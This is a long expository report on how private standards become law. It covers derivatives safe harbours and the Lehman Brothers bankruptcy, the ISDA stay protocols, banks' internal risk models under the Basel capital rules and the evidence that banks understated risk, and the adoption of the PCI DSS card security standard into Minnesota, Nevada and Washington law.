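The privilege leaves derivatives dealers with less to lose and other creditors with more, which gives the other creditors a reason to watch the firm more closely. Roe argues that at a large financial firm they often can't, because they are bank depositors, insurance customers or the government as its likely rescuer, and none of these can follow a derivatives portfolio from day to day. His argument is good for the largest firms but weaker for a company whose other lenders are banks and bond funds. Roe concedes that most of the costs and benefits have not been measured empirically, and that the growth of the market may have prompted the legislation as well as resulted from it.

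*Should Derivatives Be Privileged in Bankruptcy?* (Bolton and Oehmke, 2015) uses a formal model to examine the common claim that giving derivatives dealers priority makes it cheaper for firms to insure themselves. Suppose a firm owes its lender 110 but will have only 80 in a bad year. It buys a derivative that pays it 30 if a market index falls and costs it 10 if the index doesn't. The index usually falls in the firm's bad years, but when it doesn't, the firm has only 80 to pay the 110 it owes the lender and the 10 it owes the dealer. If the dealer is paid first, the lender receives 70 instead of 80.

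The lender foresees this and demands more than 110 from the start. The firm then needs a larger derivative to cover the larger debt, and the dealer has to back its promise with more collateral, which is costly because the money could earn more elsewhere. Bolton and Oehmke find that, for a single firm, this extra cost wipes out the saving from priority.

The result can reverse if the dealer has many clients that run into trouble at different times. The money it collects from failed clients then helps cover what it owes to others, so it needs less collateral. In the model, priority is efficient only if this benefit is large enough. That may be the case in normal times, but the benefit shrinks when many clients fail for the same reason, as they tend to do in a financial crisis.

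### Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with more than 900,000 derivatives contracts, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Its trading partners used the safe harbours on an unprecedented scale. Four days before the filing, according to Roe, J.P. Morgan froze $17 billion of Lehman's cash and securities and demanded $5 billion more in collateral. An ordinary lender would have risked having to return the $5 billion.

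Lehman's trading partners closed out the vast majority of its derivatives within a couple of weeks, and none of those partners failed, according to the bankruptcy scholar David Skeel, whom Schwarcz and Sharon cite. Supporters of netting can use this as evidence that it prevents a chain of failures. But the government was rescuing the financial system at the same time. It lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG, a huge seller of derivatives, and guaranteed money market funds after one of them lost $785 million on Lehman's short-term debt and suffered a run. Either netting or the rescues may have protected Lehman's trading partners.

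The closing out was also less orderly than Skeel's summary suggests. Fleming and Sarkar, economists at the New York Fed, found in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* that smaller customers ended their contracts within weeks, while the contracts of large institutions, few in number but a significant share of the value, took several years to end. The Federal Reserve (2017) noted that firms that owed Lehman money typically chose not to terminate and simply stopped paying. The right to terminate thus worked as an option that a firm could use when Lehman owed it money and leave unused when it owed Lehman.

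Fleming and Sarkar calculated that Lehman's creditors recovered about 28% of what they were owed, less than the average for comparable firms. Lehman's court-appointed examiner reported that the suddenness of the filing had destroyed up to $75 billion of value. The losses included 70% of Lehman's $48 billion in derivatives receivables, which it could otherwise have unwound. Others believe that Lehman ultimately lost little on derivatives because the court reduced its trading partners' exaggerated claims.

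Even the $75 billion is mainly evidence of poor preparation. Lehman's managers hired bankruptcy lawyers only five days before the filing and still expected a rescue. The Cleveland Fed's *How Well Does Bankruptcy Work When Large Financial Firms Fail?* examined the same case and found no clear evidence that bankruptcy law is inadequate for such firms. Lehman's failure does show that the exemptions let trading partners end their contracts all at once, and regulators decided to change this feature.

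### The stay protocols and the 2017 rules

The United States already had a partial remedy. When the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes over a failed bank, the law suspends termination rights for about one business day so that the agency can transfer the bank's contracts to a solvent firm. Congress created a similar power for other large financial companies in 2010. But a foreign court might ignore the suspension, and the law did not cover cross-defaults in an ordinary bankruptcy.

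A cross-default clause lets a firm end its trades with one company because an affiliated company has failed. Many large banks now plan for only the parent company to enter bankruptcy if they fail. The parent's shareholders and bondholders would absorb the losses while the subsidiaries kept trading and paying their debts. Cross-default clauses would defeat this plan, because the parent's bankruptcy would allow trading partners to end their trades with healthy subsidiaries.

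Regulators in several countries pressed for a contractual stay. Andrew Gracie of the Bank of England argued in 2014 that a bank's entry into resolution, the official process for handling its failure, should not by itself let others terminate their contracts with it. ISDA published a protocol that year, a standard amendment that a firm signs once to change its contracts with every other signatory. Eighteen large banks agreed to sign it. A 2015 version added repos and securities lending. The FDIC (2017) records that ISDA drew it up in consultation with American and foreign regulators.

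The protocol had two main parts. Signatories accepted the special resolution laws of the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland, wherever their contracts were made, and they gave up most cross-default rights. The big banks had good reason to sign, since their plans for surviving a crisis depended on it, but their customers would lose a way out of their contracts. Asset managers and others told the Federal Reserve that their duties to clients prevented them from giving up these rights when no law yet required it.

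In 2017 three bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, therefore made such terms compulsory. Their rules apply to the largest banks, then eight American groups and, by the law firm Proskauer's count, the US operations of 20 foreign ones. These banks may not enter into a derivative or repo that lets the other side terminate because one of the bank's affiliates has failed. If an affiliate has guaranteed the contract, the other side must generally wait until 5 p.m. on the next business day or for 48 hours, whichever is later. It can then terminate only in certain cases, for instance if nobody has taken over the guarantee. A firm that terminates after an affiliate's failure and claims another reason must prove its case by "clear and convincing evidence".

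The requirement took effect in stages from 1 January 2019. It also covered old contracts if the parties later signed a new one, so customers had to accept the terms or stop dealing with the biggest banks.

A bank could comply by rewriting its contracts one customer at a time or by using ISDA's protocol. The Federal Reserve accepted the protocol even though it gave creditors some protections that the rule did not allow. In return, regulators got a text that changed all of a signatory's existing contracts and applied to every covered bank, including those that joined later. It also included foreign resolution laws, which an American rule could not impose on the whole market. Because the stay was a term of the contract, a court in London or Tokyo could enforce it without deferring to an American statute.

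ISDA also needed the regulators. The protocol's provisions on American bankruptcy had no effect until US regulations put them into force. The protocol could apply across borders, but compelling reluctant customers to accept its terms required public rules, which had limited reach.

This bargain also favored the firms that had helped draft the protocol. Many smaller market participants complained that they had played no part in the drafting. The Federal Reserve responded by allowing a second, narrower version for the United States, limited to contracts with the covered banks. ISDA still wrote the clauses, but regulators decided which ones would count. The Federal Reserve refused to let customers choose which banks to sign up with, or to accept a fixed list of existing banks, because either choice would have lost the benefit of treating everyone alike. It also refused to carry over an ISDA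 exemption for one kind of customer trade.

No failure of a giant bank has yet tested the new terms. When Credit Suisse, one of the foreign banks covered, neared collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS instead of putting it into resolution.

The rules also did not change the Bankruptcy Code, so when a company that is itself party to the contract, such as a hedge fund or energy trader, enters ordinary bankruptcy, its trading partners can still terminate and seize collateral immediately. Schwarcz proposes a short stay on close-out for bankrupt firms generally, which a judge could extend if mass terminations threatened to spread distress. He would also narrow the list of exempt contracts.

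The safe harbours become harder to change as more lawyers draft ordinary loans to fit them. Regulators and the big banks do not agree that the safe harbours as a whole are defective. They did agree that cross-defaults were a problem, but took nine years after Lehman's failure to make the remedy compulsory.

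## Banks' own risk models in capital rules

ISDA wrote contract terms that legislatures then protected. In bank capital rules, public authorities wrote the rule themselves but let each large bank supply the risk estimates that determine how much capital it must hold. The banks argued, probably correctly, that they understood their own risks better than any regulator could, but they also saved money whenever their estimates were low.

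### Capital and risk weights

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders have put in plus the profits it has kept. A bank with $100 of loans, $92 of deposits and $8 of capital can lose $8 before its depositors, or the government that insures them, lose anything. Shareholders usually want less capital than the public does, because a government guarantee makes deposits cheap and someone else bears the largest losses. Governments therefore set a minimum.

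The Basel Committee agreed the first international minimum for bank capital, Basel I, in 1988. The committee's standards aren't binding until national authorities adopt them, but most do. Basel I required capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets, which a bank calculates by multiplying each asset by a weight and adding up the results. Mortgages had a weight of 50% and company loans 100%, so a bank needed 4m of capital for 100m of mortgages and 8m for 100m of company loans.

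The weights were the same for every company, so a bank could replace a loan to a sound manufacturer with a loan to a struggling one and earn more interest without needing extra capital. Bankers and supervisors both considered this a defect, and it became the main argument for letting banks measure risk themselves.

### RiskMetrics and the 1996 amendment

Banks first won that argument for trading. Basel I did little to address the risk of price changes in the bonds, currencies and derivatives that banks trade. In April 1993 the committee proposed a standard method, with fixed capital charges for each type of position and little allowance for gains in one market offsetting losses in another.

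Large banks already used a different measure, value at risk (VaR). A one-day VaR of $10 million at 99% confidence means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. Suppose a bank holds $100 million of a currency whose daily changes have a standard deviation of 0.6%. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the VaR is 2.33 × $0.6 million, or $1.4 million. A second position of the same size, unrelated to the first, raises the total to only $2.0 million, because both will seldom lose heavily on the same day. If the rules instead set a fixed charge for each position and added the charges together, the second position would double the requirement.

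In October 1994 JPMorgan published its own VaR method under the name RiskMetrics, and it gave away the daily data on volatility and correlation that other firms needed to use it. The method gave recent days the most weight:

variance today = 0.94 × variance estimated yesterday + 0.06 × (latest daily return)²

RiskMetrics gave smaller banks a ready-made model and the whole industry a common vocabulary. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), an association of large international banks, and its members objected that the Basel Committee's 1993 proposal would make them run a second, cruder system alongside their own. The committee conceded the point in a new proposal in April 1995. In January 1996 it amended the Basel accord to let banks with approved models calculate their trading capital from their own value-at-risk (VaR) figures.

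The industry had won the use of internal models, but the committee still decided how conservative they had to be. Banks had to use 99% confidence and a ten-day period, and to multiply the result by at least three, which many of them thought excessive. The past data also had to be at least six months old on average. In JPMorgan's RiskMetrics formula the average age is about 17 trading days, so banks could not use it unchanged.

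### The backtesting multiplier

A supervisor can check a VaR model by counting exceptions, the days on which the bank lost more than its VaR. A sound 99% model should produce two or three in a year of 250 trading days. Under the 1996 rules, a bank with up to four exceptions in the past year was in the green zone and kept the multiplier of 3. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rose in steps from 3.4 to 3.85. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier was 4 and supervisors presumed the model was faulty.

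The table assumes a bank with a true one-day VaR of $10 million and normally distributed losses. Banks convert a one-day figure to ten days by multiplying it by the square root of ten, about 3.16.

| One-day VaR the bank reports | Capital at first | Expected exceptions in a year | New multiplier | Capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $95m | 2–3 | 3 | $95m |
| $8m | $76m | 8 | 3.75 | $95m |
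| $5m | $47m | 31 | 4 | $63m |

A bank that reports $8 million ends up with the same requirement as an honest bank, but only after a delay. The committee designed the steps to restore the missing capital, and they include no fine for the period when it was missing. A bank that reports $5 million still has a lower requirement than an honest bank after the steps are applied, unless the supervisor withdraws approval of its model. The scheme therefore relied on the supervisor's willingness to act in the worst cases.

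The delay is most valuable to a bank that is short of capital now and hopes to raise it more cheaply later. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether such banks report too little risk. They used 497 quarterly observations of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, and counted exceptions in the quarter after a change in a bank's capital. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but it should still have an exception on only one day in a hundred. More frequent exceptions suggest that its VaR was too low for its risk.

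When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. The estimate accounted for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter. The link was stronger in banks with large trading businesses and when the whole financial system was under stress. After markets became more volatile, weakly capitalised banks also raised their reported VaR less than other banks, which suggests one way they kept the figure down.

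Another explanation is that some banks had bad models, which failed in the crisis just as their capital ran out. To test which explanation was right, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank just over the line already faces much of the extra scrutiny, so it has less to lose from another exception. Such banks had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under the line. The test reasonably assumes that model quality does not change sharply at the line, although a bank that has just had five exceptions may have a somewhat worse model than one that has had four.

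In the banks' favour, the same data show that in calm years most of them reported more risk than they had. A sound model should produce 0.63 exceptions a quarter, but the average between 2002 and 2006 was only 0.09. Between 2007 and 2009 the average rose to 1.52, so the models understated risk in the crisis. UBS had 25 exceptions in a single quarter.

### Internal credit ratings in Basel II

The 1996 amendment encouraged banks to ask for the same treatment for loans, which tie up far more capital. In 1998 both the IIF and ISDA urged the committee to let banks' models determine capital for credit risk. The committee decided in 1999 that full credit models were not ready. A trading desk produces about 250 daily results a year to check a model against, but a borrower either defaults in a given year or doesn't, and good borrowers rarely default.

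Basel II, published in 2004, was a compromise in which banks would estimate the risk of each loan and the committee would supply the formula that turned those estimates into capital requirements. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) notes that much of the banks' lobbying before Basel II aimed to reduce capital charges. But the committee also wanted banks to invest in better risk management, and it offered slightly lower requirements to encourage them.

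Banks could keep a standard method close to Basel I or apply to use internal ratings. In the simpler "foundation" version, the bank estimates only the probability that a borrower will default within a year (PD). In the "advanced" version it also estimates the share of the loan it would lose after a default, called loss given default (LGD), and how much the borrower would owe by then. For a company loan the core of the formula is:

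stressed default rate = N[(N⁻¹(PD) + 3.09 × √R) ÷ √(1 − R)]

capital per unit lent = LGD × (stressed default rate − PD) × adjustments

N is the cumulative normal distribution and N⁻¹ is its inverse. R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together, and the committee set it between 12% and 24%, depending on the PD. The figure 3.09 corresponds to a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand years.

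For a loan with a PD of 0.38%, the formula gives a default rate of about 8.3% in the very bad year. Subtracting the 0.38% the bank should already expect and multiplying by the foundation version's standard LGD of 45% gives 3.6% of the amount lent. Adjustments for the length of the loan and a general safety margin raise the requirement to 5.2%, equivalent to a risk weight of 65%. If a bank using the advanced version estimates the LGD at 30%, the requirement falls by a third, to about 3.5%.

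A bank needed its supervisor's approval for each model. In Germany it had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model measured risk adequately. It also had to check approved models every year. Once a set of loans had moved to internal ratings, the bank could not move individual loans back. These were real safeguards, but many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors examined them one at a time.

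### The test on German loans

The slow approval process created a natural experiment. Between 2008 and 2012, a German bank could have some loans under internal ratings and others still under the standard method. It estimated default probabilities for both groups, but only the estimates for the first group affected its capital requirements. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares the two groups using the central bank's register of loans above €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 had adopted internal ratings, and they held about half of the loans.

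| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–12 | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not yet affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loan observations | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Average estimated PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks predicted too few defaults in every year, in both recession and recovery, when the estimate determined their capital requirement, and slightly too many when it did not. The two groups might have contained different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same company in the same year. Every bank should arrive at about the same figure, since a probability of default describes the borrower and not the loan. But estimates that counted towards capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. Correcting the gap would raise the capital requirement for a typical loan by 12.5%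 to 17.5%.

The errors were largest at low estimated default probabilities, where a small reduction in the estimate sharply cuts the capital the formula requires. In the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average estimated default probability was 0.06%, but the actual default rate was 0.53%, almost nine times as high. Banks held €1.90 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending to these borrowers, while the formula would have required €6.10 at the actual default rate. Across all the internally rated loans, Behn and colleagues put the shortfall at €34.7 billion, or 76% of the existing requirement for the unsecured part. This total is rough, and much weaker evidence than the comparison within companies, because it applies a formula meant for long-run averages to default rates from a few unusual years.

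The problem was concentrated in new loans, where a loan officer could leave unfavourable impressions of a company's managers out of the rating. Banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans, whose estimated probability of default did not change significantly when they moved to internal ratings. The supervisor would have noticed if a bank had lowered thousands of existing estimates, but an optimistic rating of a new customer looks like ordinary judgement.

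A "winner's curse" could also lead an honest bank to produce low estimates, but it doesn't seem to explain why the interest rates on the loans were higher. Suppose three banks put a company's PD at 0.4%, 0.6% and 0.8%. The first offers the cheapest loan and wins the business, so only the lowest estimate enters the register. The loans should then have had low interest rates too. The banks apparently charged for risk that their capital estimates left out. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and their evidence on interest rates is thinner than the rest because they had to infer the rates from repayments and company accounts, which they could do for only 11,759 of the observations.

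Supervisors could not see the interest rates and had to judge each model on few defaults. Anyone checking an AI developer's assessment of its own models also depends heavily on what the developer discloses. Behn and colleagues doubt that having supervisors write the models would have solved the problem, because banks would have adapted to those too.

Only large banks could afford the new risk-modelling systems. After the reform, they increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the standard method. The reform, which was meant to make large banks safer, therefore also gave them a cost advantage over small banks.

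### The international evidence

Mariathasan and Merrouche found a pattern similar to Germany's among 115 banks in 21 countries between 2004 and 2010. After a bank received approval to use internal ratings, its risk-weighted assets fell on average from 51.5% to 48.6% of its total assets. That was enough to raise a typical bank's reported capital ratio from 10.6% to 11.2% without any new capital.

A lower ratio could be good news if banks had moved into safer assets or found that old loans were safer than Basel I assumed. Mariathasan and Merrouche had only 148 observations to test the first explanation. In that test, the effect of approval was no longer statistically significant, so safer lending may account for some of the fall. But it does not easily explain why the fall was largest at banks with little capital, and smaller where each supervisor oversaw fewer banks and auditors faced more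 legal liability. Nor does it easily explain why, among banks that later failed or needed rescue, reported risk rose beforehand only at those that had not yet adopted internal ratings.

The American evidence comes from syndicated loans, in which several banks jointly lend to one company. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrower. Those banks' estimates also explained loan prices less well, as one would expect if the banks had left out information they used to set the prices.

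### The defence of internal models

The IIF has argued that internal models cannot have caused the financial crisis because, as the Institute of Economic Affairs reports, most banks only began using them in 2008. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames credit ratings under Basel II for the crisis, but it does not cover trading, where banks had used their own models to calculate capital requirements since the late 1990s. It also does not address the German results, which begin in 2008.

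A better defence is that models distinguish good borrowers from bad ones, which a flat weight cannot do. The German study supports this, since the approved models ranked companies by risk slightly better than the models still awaiting approval, even though they underestimated the overall level of defaults. If regulators abandoned models completely, they would lose this ranking and bring back banks' incentive to lend to the riskiest company in each category.

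Defenders also point out that a bank may have low risk weights because its loans are safe. Without those low weights, a lender with a long record of very few mortgage losses would have to hold capital against losses it is unlikely to suffer, and might charge its customers more or sell the loans. This is a good argument for letting risk weights differ somewhat between banks, but it is harder to apply to Europe as a whole. According to VoxEU, average risk weights at Europe's 50 largest banking groups fell significantly between 2008 and 2014, while credit risk rose in most countries.

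### The output floor

Regulators corrected the trading rules first. In 2009 the committee required banks to add a second VaR calculated from a period of severe market stress. The losses of 2007 and 2008 had publicly exposed the trading models' failure day by day. But mistakes in credit ratings take years to show, and a bank can blame the economy for any single default.

The first clear official sign of trouble with credit ratings came in 2010, from an exercise in which Britain's Financial Services Authority asked banks to assess the same hypothetical portfolio. The banks' models implied widely different capital requirements. In 2013 the European Banking Authority reported that fundamentals left almost 30% of the variation in risk weights across 89 banks unexplained. Both exercises showed that a capital ratio depended partly on who had calculated it, without showing that banks were cheating.

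Basel III, agreed in 2010, introduced a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. A bank can't reduce the capital this ratio requires by changing a risk estimate, so Mariathasan and Merrouche recommend it as a check on manipulation. *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025) also favours simple measures of this kind. But the international minimum is only 3%, so it often has no effect on a bank whose loans have moderate risk weights.

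In March 2016 the committee proposed to end the use of internal ratings for some borrowers, including banks, and to limit how much models could lower capital requirements elsewhere. It consulted on a minimum for modelled requirements of between 60% and 90% of the standard requirement. The final agreement of December 2017 was milder, and let banks keep estimating default probabilities for other banks and large companies, but no longer the share of a loan they would lose in a default (LGD). The committee set the minimum, called the output floor, at 72.5%.

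Suppose a bank has 100m of company loans with a standard weight of 100%.

| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 100m | 8m |
| Bank's model, with a weight of 40% | 40m | 3.2m |
| Output floor, 72.5% of the standard figure | 72.5m | 5.8m |

The floor raises the capital requirement by 2.6m but still leaves it 2.2m below what the standard method would require. If the loans are as risky as the standard weight assumes, the requirement is still too low for their risk.

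The actual floor applies to a bank's total risk-weighted assets, not to each group of loans. Suppose the same bank has another 100m of loans to weaker companies, which its model gives a weight of 110%. The standard total is 200m, so the floor is 145m. The bank's models produce a total of 150m, which is above the floor, so the floor has no effect. The first group of loans keeps its weight of 40%, even if that is far too low. The floor limits how far a bank's models can reduce its total requirement, but it does not identify which estimates are too low.

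The committee also set minimum values for some of the banks' estimates and tightened the methods for producing them. Supervisors began to examine banks' models more closely as well. American regulators issued general guidance in 2011 on how banks should check their models, and in 2017 the European Central Bank started a review of internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations.

### Where the floor stands in late 2026

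The committee planned to introduce the floor in January 2022 and raise it to 72.5% by 2027, then postponed both dates by a year during the pandemic. None of the three largest Western jurisdictions met the new dates.

The European Union introduced the floor at 50% in January 2025. It is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030 under current law. Until the end of 2032, banks may use a standard weight of 65% instead of 100% for companies without an external credit rating if they estimate the company's probability of default at 0.5% or less. This lowers the full floor on 100m of such loans from 5.8m of capital to 3.8m. The concession depends on the same kind of estimate that the floor is meant to check, and it covers the low-risk range in which German banks made their largest errors.

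The United Kingdom plans to start in January 2027 and also to reach the full level in 2030. In January 2025, its regulator postponed the start by a year, citing the competitiveness of British banks and uncertainty about American plans.

In the United States, Congress had limited the effect of banks' own models much earlier. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest banks to meet their minimum capital requirement under the standard method even if their own models give a lower figure. This is in effect a floor of 100%, although American regulators define the standard method themselves. The wider Basel III package has taken much longer. Regulators proposed a version in 2023, which banks fiercely opposed. According to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), regulators rescinded it in March 2026 and issued three new proposals.

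The new US Basel III proposal had no compliance deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). Banking and housing groups asked for the rules to take effect no earlier than 2028 (Wolak, 2026, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*). On 1 December 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress she expected the central bank to approve final rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

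| Step | Year | Years after the 2010 exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee agrees the output floor | 2017 | 7 |
| EU introduces it at 50% | 2025 | 15 |
| UK is due to introduce it | 2027 | 17 |
| EU and UK are due to reach 72.5% | 2030 | 20 |

The delay would be shorter if counted from the academic studies, which appeared from about 2013 and gave much better evidence of deliberate under-reporting. Banks also never accepted that their models were defective in general, so part of the delay was a political dispute over cost rather than lock-in. But supervisors had agreed on a remedy by 2017, and putting it fully into effect in Europe will take almost twice as long as reaching that agreement did. Large banks had by 2017 built their lending and computer systems around internal ratings. Each government also had a reason to wait for the others, since the first to raise requirements would put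 its own banks at a disadvantage.

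## The card networks' security standard in state law

Five competing card networks (American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa) wrote the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in 2004. It covers any firm that stores, processes or transmits card data. Most of these firms are not card networks, so the standard differs from the cybersecurity checklist that banks later wrote for themselves. Merchants follow it because their contracts require them to. Between 2007 and 2010, Minnesota, Nevada and Washington wrote some or all of it into state law, each by a different method.

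### The standard and the merchant's bank

In September 2006 the networks founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain the standard. Each network remained in charge of its own compliance programme, according to the council's founding announcement, *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006). Merchants and banks can comment on drafts and elect most of an advisory board. The five networks share ownership and governance equally (PCI Security Standards Council, *Founding Members*).

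The *2024 Payment Security Report* from Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security assessments, lists the standard's twelve requirements. Firms must run firewalls or similar network controls, replace insecure default settings, protect stored card data, encrypt card data sent over public networks, defend against malicious software and keep their own software secure. They must also limit access to people who need it, identify each user, restrict physical access, log all access, test their security regularly and maintain security policies. These requirements contain hundreds of detailed controls. One of the strictest forbids merchants to keep the full magnetic stripe data, the printed security code or the PIN after the bank authorises a sale, because criminals use such data to make counterfeit cards.

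Larger merchants are checked more closely. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which all merchants fill in a questionnaire about themselves and hire an approved company to scan their systems over the internet. Those with more than six million card transactions a year also need an on-site audit, as do some with more than one million. The council approves the auditors and scanning companies but cannot punish a merchant that fails.

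Enforcing the standard falls largely to the merchant's bank, which handles the merchant's card payments and can close its account. Fines for non-compliance reportedly run from $5,000 to $100,000 a month, although the council publishes no schedule. Park and Hastings (2025) point out in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* that the bank earns money from the merchant and may lose that business to a competitor if it is strict. They recommend an independent monitor. A survey of merchants' banks supports their suspicion that enforcement is light. Only two respondents reported a fine after a breach, and the average was $18,500 per incident, according to Digital Transactions, a trade magazine.

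### Three ways to write it into law

In 2007 five states were considering bills to let banks recover the costs of a breach from the merchant responsible, and Minnesota passed its bill that year. The Minnesota Legislature's *Access Devices; Breach of Security* took only one rule from PCI DSS, the ban on keeping stripe data, security codes and PINs "subsequent to the authorization of the transaction". For PIN debit sales the limit is 48 hours after authorisation. If a firm that has broken the rule suffers a breach, it must reimburse the banks that issued the cards for replacing them, closing accounts and refunding fraudulent charges. InfoLawGroup's *Minnesota's "Plastic Card Security Act"* (2007) reports that replacing a card allegedly cost $20 to $50. At $20 a card, replacements alone would cost $20 million after a breach affecting a million cards, far more than the contractual fines.

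Nevada went much further in 2009. Its statute, which FindLaw reproduces, requires any firm that accepts cards in the state to "comply with the current version" of the whole standard. A firm that complies is not liable for damages from a breach unless its gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused the breach.

Washington's 2010 law does not require anyone to follow PCI DSS. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Liability of processors, businesses, and vendors*, a card processor or large merchant must pay to replace Washington residents' cards if its failure to take reasonable care causes a breach. The firm is exempt if the card data was encrypted or if the firm "was certified compliant" with PCI DSS in an assessment during the previous year. An earlier draft, the Washington State Legislature's *2SHB 1149* (2009), would have required both encryption and certification.

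| | Minnesota (2007) | Nevada (2009) | Washington (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of PCI DSS used | One rule, copied into the statute | The whole current version | Certification under the version in force |
| Merchants covered | All that accept cards | All that accept cards | Those with over six million card transactions a year |
| Effect on liability | Violators pay banks' costs after a breach | Firms that comply owe no damages, with exceptions | Certified firms need not pay for new cards under this law |
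| Effect of a new version | None | Changes the legal duty | Changes the test for the safe harbour |

The difference between complying and holding a certificate matters most after a breach. Investigators often find that a certified firm had let some control lapse, and the networks may then withdraw its compliant status. Washington's legislature anticipated this and made the assessment "nonrevocable" for deciding liability. A firm with a recent certificate therefore keeps its protection even if it had stopped complying when the breach occurred. In Nevada the same firm would lose its protection, because protection there depends on actual compliance.

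Washington's rule is easier for a court to apply and gives firms a reason to get certified. Because it rewards firms for holding a certificate, its value to the public depends on how well certificates reflect firms' actual security.

### A legal duty that changes without a vote

A law that names a fixed edition of a private standard goes out of date. Nevada avoided this by referring to the current version, including any version from a successor to the council. Whenever the council edits the text, Nevada merchants' legal duties change without needing approval from any legislator or state official. InfoLawGroup's *Nevada's Security of Personal Information Law Post Four* (2009), published the year the law passed, identified the standard's constant updates as one of the law's biggest problems.

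Version 4.0 of the standard contained 64 new requirements, according to Verizon (2023), and was the biggest revision since 2004. It took effect in the spring of 2024, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to comply fully. One new requirement, which became part of Nevada law without a vote there, obliges merchants to list and authorise the scripts, or small programs, that run on their payment pages. It was added because criminals had begun to tamper with these scripts to copy card details as customers typed them.

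Minnesota's law, by contrast, has not changed since 2007. It restricts the card data merchants can keep after a sale, but thieves no longer depend on stored data. In the 2013 breach at the retailer Target, malicious software copied stripe data at the checkout before Target's systems encrypted it. On this evidence, Nevada's reference to the current version of the standard protected better against lock-in.

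Nevada gives up public control over the content of its law by automatically adopting each new version of the council's standard. Federal courts have upheld FINRA partly because the SEC can change its rules, and nobody in Nevada's government has a similar power over the council. The federal doctrine in those cases applies only to Congress, and state legislatures face limits in their own constitutions. Nevada's legislature can repeal the reference to the standard, but until it does, any weakening of the standard would weaken the law on the same day. The risk is smaller in practice because the council writes for a world market and has little reason to tailor its text to one state. Nevada merchants' contracts also already required them to follow each new version.

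The Nevada statute leaves even its deadline to outsiders, requiring compliance by the date that the standard or the council sets. Fox Rothschild's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard Comes to Nevada* (2009) objected that the standard then contained no such dates, because the card companies set them separately. Nevada has nevertheless written another outside standard into law. Since 2021, state agencies have had to follow, as far as practicable, the "current version" of security controls from the Center for Internet Security, a private non-profit, according to Justia's *NRS 603A.210* (2019).

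### How many firms comply

In 2009 Visa told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that about 90% of large American merchants had shown they complied with the standard. Verizon's figures are far lower because it checks firms several months before their annual assessment, when they have had less time to prepare. eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014) reports that the share with every control in place was 11.1% in 2013, up from 7.5% the year before. The share peaked at 55.4% in 2016, then fell to 32.4% in 2022 and 14.3% in 2023. Nearly all of these firms had passed an earlier assessment.

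The figures are low partly because the measure requires every control to be in place. If a firm has 300 controls and each has an independent 99.5% chance of being in place on a given day, all 300 will be in place only 22% of the time. Verizon found that 4.5% of controls were missing in 2023, when firms were also preparing for version 4.0. The samples also seem to have been small. The report's main percentages are consistent with samples of about 34 firms in 2022 and 63 in 2023, so the 32.4% may represent only 11 firms.

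Park and Hastings compare that 32.4% with success rates of 92% for American health privacy law and 87% for the European Union's data protection law. The comparison is weak because they had no compliance data for the two laws. Instead, they took the share of organisations that were penalised, multiplied it by 10,000, and subtracted the result from one, so a regulator that never punished anyone would have a success rate of 100%. Their argument about the bank's conflict of interest does not depend on these numbers.

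### Breaches at certified firms

Assessors certified Target's systems in September 2013. In *Testimony of John Mulligan* (Mulligan, 2014), Target's finance chief told a Senate committee that intruders entered on 12 November and stole data from about 40 million payment cards. He said the company had met about 300 requirements. Under Washington's rule, the two-month-old certificate could have protected Target from banks' claims for the cost of replacing cards.

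Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, had also been on Visa's public list of compliant companies before its breach. Visa removed it afterwards, along with another processor, RBS WorldPay. Visa told the 2009 hearing that it knew of no firm that had suffered a breach while fully compliant, and that gaps in the firm's controls had been a major contributor in every case it reviewed. In a 2015 press release, *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment*, Verizon made a similar claim about the breaches it had studied.

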